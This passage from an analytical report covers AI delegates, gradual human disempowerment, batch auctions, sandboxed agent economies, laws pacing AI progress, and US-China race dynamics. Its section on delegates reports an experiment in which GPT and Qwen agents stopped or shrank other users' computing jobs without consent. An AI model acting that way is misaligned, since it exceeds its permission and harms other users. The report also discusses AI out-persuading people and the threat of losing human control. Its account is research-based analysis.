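A live test was less encouraging. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, ran a public website where agents interviewed their users and then debated and ranked proposals for them. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled each other more than those based on an interview with the user about the topic (average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Users could correct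 their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 did. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that people will weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they save, so many might accept a mediocre delegate.

Delegates that think alike can also serve everyone badly. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, most agents avoided the nearly empty road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all end up on one road.

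Some delegates may also act more aggressively than others. When Paliskara and colleagues had agents share a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall, so a developer might not see the interference as a fault.

### Whether people's goals stay their own

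A delegate that learns its user's views can also change them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat. AI moved them 4.6 points further, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared.

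Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and people could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones.

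Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The remaining effect is small, but it came from one conversation of about 14 minutes, and people might talk to their delegates every day. The participants were volunteers in paid online studies, so people who avoid such conversations may respond differently.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

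Even with faithful delegates, people's wishes matter only if institutions act on them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI plans to take over. In their view, states and firms have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and consent, and that pressure fades as machines replace people in three connected parts of society.

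In the economy, firms that keep human staff lose business to cheaper rivals that use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will lose out first to teams of humans with AI assistants, and only later to AI working alone. As workers lose wages, they lose influence as customers. They also lose the power that striking gives them. If people produce 60% of output and a tenth of them stop work, output falls by about 6%. If they produce only 5%, it falls by about 0.5%. A few workers in essential jobs could still halt the economy, but that gives power to those workers, not to citizens in general.

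States would also need people less. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls, and much of it could come from AI companies instead. Rulers have also needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders that machines might carry out. In August 1991, for example, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that governments built welfare states partly to head off revolution. He thinks that elites who no longer depended on the population for production or military power would have a reason to dismantle public education and none to support a basic income, though he presents this as an unlikely extreme.

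Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas used to spread only through people, so ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. AI can write news, make entertainment and keep people company, and it could spread ideas that don't benefit people, some of which might persuade them that machines should make the decisions.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. As AI companies grow richer, they can spend more on lobbying, and a government that depends on their taxes has less reason to restrain them. Companies that also supply the news can influence what voters ask for. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who expect AI to centralise much of the economy, warn that this tends to centralise political power as well. They cite lobbying and control of information, and add that if people expect less reward for learning, they may study less and take less part in politics. But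 they think the outcome depends less on centralisation than on how society holds the powerful to account.

People could lose influence even while the law still names them as the authority. Every act of the British parliament needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way to restore it, so predicting permanent disempowerment is a much stronger claim than predicting a temporary loss of influence.

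David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that making each AI obey its operator would not be enough, because the problem is what firms and governments have reason to ask AIs to do. He estimated a 70 to 80% chance that most of what people value will be destroyed by 2100. His argument is a reason to expect human influence to weaken, but the estimate can't be calculated from it.

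### Whether votes, ownership and resistance can hold

*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and can tax it to support those who lose their jobs. But these are the formal powers that Kulveit and colleagues expect to become ineffective, so listing them does not answer the concern. Pensioners are better evidence, because they produce little and rich democracies still pay them pensions and treat their illnesses, partly because they vote. However, pensioners also have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire. In a society where nobody's work mattered, people would not have the support of such workers.

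Owning a share of the machines could replace some of the wages people lose. If machines earned 90% of national income and a public fund owned a third of them, citizens would receive 30% of national income, about half of what workers earn now. Courts would have to protect the fund from the government and from the companies it invests in. Law-following AI agents would refuse to help a leader seize the fund illegally, but a legislature could still abolish it by law.

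Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. This is a good objection to the idea of a single, worldwide loss of human power. But the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges, and the screenwriters won limits on AI while studios still needed them. Resistance therefore looks most promising before machines replace the people who resist.

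AI could also give citizens more power. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly to bargain with a factory that wants to pollute more. Today, organising so many people would take months, and most wouldn't bother. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could likewise help small charities compete with richer rivals. These gains depend on citizens having AI about as capable as the AI that governments and large firms use. A government that feared protest might not allow citizens to have it.

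### Evidence from resource-rich states

Some governments already get most of their revenue from oil or minerals instead of their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares them with future states that would be funded by taxes on AI, and argues that such governments have little reason to look after their people. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments provide free schooling and health care and employ many of their citizens, but those citizens cannot vote their rulers out. The Gulf states therefore suggest that a government can look after people it doesn't depend on for revenue while giving them little power over it.

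Norway is more encouraging, because it has put its oil money into a public fund worth well over $1 trillion and remains a democracy. But it was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still relies on its workers for most of its economy, so it has never faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Researchers disagree about the general pattern. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil has helped autocrats stay in power, especially since the 1970s, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no such effect.

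If Norway's success came from having strong institutions before the oil money arrived, the order of events matters for AI too. *Token Taxes* proposes that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to help citizens. At machine speed, they might not have much time. If people's share of output halved every two years, it would fall from 60% to 15% in one four-year American presidential term, and a law that took as long as the EU's AI Act to come into force would do so after the share had fallen below 20%.

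## Slowing the economy to the pace of human decisions

A law that takes three years to pass can still arrive in time if the economy changes slowly enough. Governments could therefore try to slow the economy down instead of speeding up oversight or handing it to machines. Slowing transactions would not necessarily slow growth, since a stock exchange could trade once an hour in an economy that doubled in size every year.

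### Trading in batches

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer offers shares at $100.00, and news makes them worth $100.05. The dealer's computer tries to withdraw the offer while other firms' computers try to buy at the old price, and the first to reach the exchange wins. If nine rivals are as fast as the dealer, the dealer loses nine times in ten. Dealers make up for these losses by charging every investor a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

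*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) proposed frequent batch auctions to end such races. The exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short interval, treats them as simultaneous, and clears them all at the price where supply equals demand. The dealer usually has time to withdraw the old offer. If it still stands when the interval ends, the rivals gain nothing from arriving a microsecond earlier and have to outbid each other for the shares, which pushes the price up to about $100.05. The 2013 paper suggested an auction every second, and the version published in 2015 suggested every tenth of a second.

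Their evidence came from two investments that follow the S&P 500 index, a future that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York. Their prices move together almost perfectly from one minute to the next, but hardly at all from one thousandth of a second to the next. When one price moves first, a fast trader can profit by trading the other investment before its price catches up. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity went from lasting 97 thousandths of a second to lasting 7, but the profit from each one stayed about the same. Firms had spent heavily to capture the same profit sooner. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, gives the example of a privately built $300 million cable.

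NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* explains that ordinary exchange records leave out the traders who lose a race. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) therefore used 2.2 billion messages to and from the London Stock Exchange, including failed orders. They estimated that races cost investors about $5 on a $100,000 trade, or about $5 billion a year in the world's share markets, and that ending the races would cut the cost of trading without delay by 17%.

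The saving is modest, but batches could also help overseers. In a letter to the CFTC, which regulates US futures, Budish and colleagues argued that batches would give regulators a clearer record of events and make small flash crashes less likely. Batches also avoid the magnet effect of circuit breakers, because each pause comes on schedule whatever the price, so nobody gains by selling before a limit is reached.

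*Libra* (2019) objects that batches have to be long to cancel even a small advantage in speed. If a trader is t behind a rival and each batch lasts L, the slower trader wins with probability

½ × (L − t) / L

A trader who is slower by one thousandth of a second wins only 25% of the time when batches last two thousandths of a second, and 49.5% of the time when they last a tenth of a second. The formula assumes that chance decides between traders in the same batch, but in the auction that Budish and colleagues propose, the slower trader could also win by offering a better price.

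### What exchanges have tried

*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that major exchanges had not adopted frequent batch auctions for their main trading. Many exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, so they have little reason to remove the advantage of speed. The American exchange IEX instead delays all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026).

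Europe has gone further. Cboe, for instance, runs auctions throughout the day, each starting when the first order arrives. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) reports that the EU's market regulator found that continuous trading on public order books declined between 2022 and 2025. Some of that business moved to periodic auctions, and some to closing auctions and dealers who trade directly with clients. In April 2026 the regulator asked for views on whether this mixture works well.

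None of these designs brings trading down to human speed. An auction every tenth of a second still means 234,000 auctions in an American trading day. Very short intervals also still allow some racing among traders, but longer ones leave prices out of date. *Optimal auction duration* (2019) considers only price accuracy and estimates that the best interval for 77 stocks on the European exchange Euronext is roughly two to ten minutes. Ten-minute intervals would mean about 50 auctions a day, few enough for a supervisor to look at each result before the next auction.

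Batch auctions could also slow AI agents that trade ordinary goods. The Texas power market already sets prices every five minutes. But waits add up along a supply chain. If a product needs ten purchases in sequence, and each waits for an hourly auction, the product takes about five hours longer on average. That delay hardly matters for furniture, but it could matter for a hospital that needs a ventilator part.

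### Walls around the agents' markets

Machines could also keep trading quickly if their trading affected people less. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with each other. A sandbox economy is permeable to the extent that events inside it affect the human economy, and vice versa.

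Agents behind an impermeable wall could cheat each other or crash a market without hurting anyone outside, so developers could test them there before using them in riskier work. But nobody outside could use what the agents produced, and Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call a fully sealed sandbox useless. A permeable wall lets an agent book its owner's holiday or order a factory's steel, but it also lets frauds and crashes spread outside. With no wall, agents take part in the existing economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this unless people deliberately prevent it.

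One partial wall they suggest exploring is a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight when anyone exchanges it for ordinary money. Suppose holders could take out at most 1% of the remaining agent money each day. In a panic, about 7% would leave within a week, giving officials time to meet. With a limit of 30% a day, 92% would leave in that time. Simon and Ando's case for slow oversight of fast parts depends on weak links, which a low limit would deliberately create.

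Losses in a sandboxed agent economy can spread to the outside economy even if nobody exchanges agent money for dollars. If a bank accepts agent money as security for a dollar loan, a crash inside the sandbox can leave the bank short of dollars within minutes. Regulators could ban such loans, but firms would look for contracts with the same effect. Goods also link the two economies, because a factory whose agents buy its steel in the sandbox will run out if trading there stops.

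Tomašev and colleagues note that the protection also depends on how much of the economy passes through the sandbox. If agents did most production, little would remain outside to protect. Brunnermeier's AI-free market isolates human traders instead, but it has the same weakness because people outside finance would still depend on what machines make.

No single firm or government controls how permeable the walls are. A company that keeps its agents behind a wall may lose business to a competitor whose agents deal directly with customers, so even companies that want walls might not build them unless their competitors do too.

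### Legal limits on the pace of AI

Governments could slow growth itself by limiting how fast AI improves. Three members of the US House of Representatives released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The act would let CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

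The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. At 30% annual growth, an economy's output would rise by almost half in those 18 months.

The act was still a discussion draft on 4 December, with one Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with pace. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that earlier proposals had stalled, including Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence. The government can already act quickly in some cases. For example, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, but LawAI criticises the department for relying on powers that Congress did not design for such systems.

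A legal limit has to be based on something measurable. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training prepares it for particular tasks. Loss falls from 3 bits per word to 2 when the chance a model typically gives the right next word rises from one in eight to one in four. Under his proposal, AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

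Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own loss curve. He supports shared measures but thinks loss alone is not enough, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stop at the agreed loss and still make its models much more capable.

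Limits on computing power have a different gap, because AI can also improve through better algorithms. Kaplan writes that these have contributed most to recent progress, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose capping all the computing power that companies use to improve AI, not just the amount used to train one model. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds AI up, because companies would relabel their research to avoid the cap. Counting everything a company does would be hardest to evade, but it would also restrict safety research.

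Regulators could check several measures together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

Pachocki's proposal has an advantage over a fixed yearly limit because it ties the speed of AI to progress in monitoring it. But a company that judged its own monitoring would have a reason to find it good enough. If strict outsiders judged it instead, and monitoring did not improve, the limit could last indefinitely.

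Limits on AI may also come too late to slow growth. Once machines can do nearly all work, they can build more machines even if AI stops improving. The machine economy described at the beginning grew by 30% a year because people put 40% of its output into new machines. If a tax on investment cut that share to 20%, the economy would grow by 10% a year. Governments could also keep the slow permit process for power stations and data centres, which already holds growth back.

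### What slower growth would cost

The table compares ten years of growth at 10% and at 30%, with this year's output as 1.

| | 10% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output in year ten | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| Total output over the ten years | 17.5 | 55.4 |

If people slowed growth by investing 20% of output instead of 40%, they would give up nearly 38 years' worth of today's output. They would have more to consume at first and would be better off for almost two years. But over the whole decade, their total consumption would be lower by about 19 years' worth of today's output, and they would end with far fewer machines.

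Slowing the economy would also lead to some deaths by delaying medical treatments. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If slower growth delayed by five years a treatment that could prevent half of those deaths, about 25 million more people would die. Governments could try to slow only dangerous work, but the same research often leads to both cures and hazards. An AI that can design medicines, for instance, may also be able to design poisons.

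Supporters of a slower path reply that it leaves time to correct mistakes. If a harm grew as fast as the economy, a correction could still work after a delay of up to about ten years at 10% growth, but less than four years at 30%. A court case as long as the Google search case would end soon enough only in the slower economy. This argument assumes that people would use the extra time, but they took 13 years to act on the warning about chlorofluorocarbons when growth was slow.

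Whether slowing growth is worth the lost output depends heavily on how far ahead one looks. Someone who cared only about total output over the next ten years should prefer 30% growth even if it carried a 68% chance of losing everything at the start, because the remaining 32% chance of fast growth would still yield more on average than the slower path. If both paths level off at 100 times today's output, the slower economy gets there 31 years later and produces about 2.5% less over a thousand years. Over that longer period, slowing down is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a permanent catastrophe by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

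Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" argues, on utilitarian grounds, that even a very long delay in technological development would be worth accepting if it slightly reduced existential risk. This kind of calculation gives output lost by people alive now the same weight as output gained by people centuries later. A patient who will die within ten years without a new treatment has good reason to reject that weighting.

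### Why two countries might race anyway

A country that slows down alone may fall behind one that doesn't. In the table, the first number in each pair shows how good the outcome is for country A, and the second shows how good it is for country B.

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B goes slowly, country A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by going slowly. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and nothing by going slowly. A therefore goes fast whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 1, although each would have had 3 if both had gone slowly. Promising to go slowly does not change this, because each country still gains by breaking the promise.

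Inspections could remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and the other country then speeds up too, so that the cheat gets 1 instead of 4. Cheating is worth 4 − 3q on average, and keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once q is above one third. If getting ahead could give a country lasting military dominance, its lead might be worth 10 instead of 4, and inspectors would have to catch more than about 78% of cheats.

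They would also have to be quick, because a country that secretly grew at 30% a year while its rival kept to 10% would be 18% ahead after one year and 40% ahead after two.

The problem is easier if very fast AI endangers the country that builds it. Suppose getting ahead alone is worth only 2, because the leader might lose control of its own machines. Then each country does best by going slowly if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Neither would have a reason to cheat a rival it trusted to go slowly, though inspections could still help by giving both countries grounds for that trust.

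How dangerous American and Chinese leaders think AI is determines which of these games describes their countries, and leaders can change their minds. Inspectors could find large data centres fairly easily because the centres use so much power. Better algorithms are much harder to detect, and if they drive most progress, an agreement that counted only chips would miss a lot of cheating. Arms negotiators faced a similar difficulty in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were harder to verify.

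In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. The channel could help each government believe that the other takes the dangers seriously, but neither would learn from it how fast the other's AI was improving.
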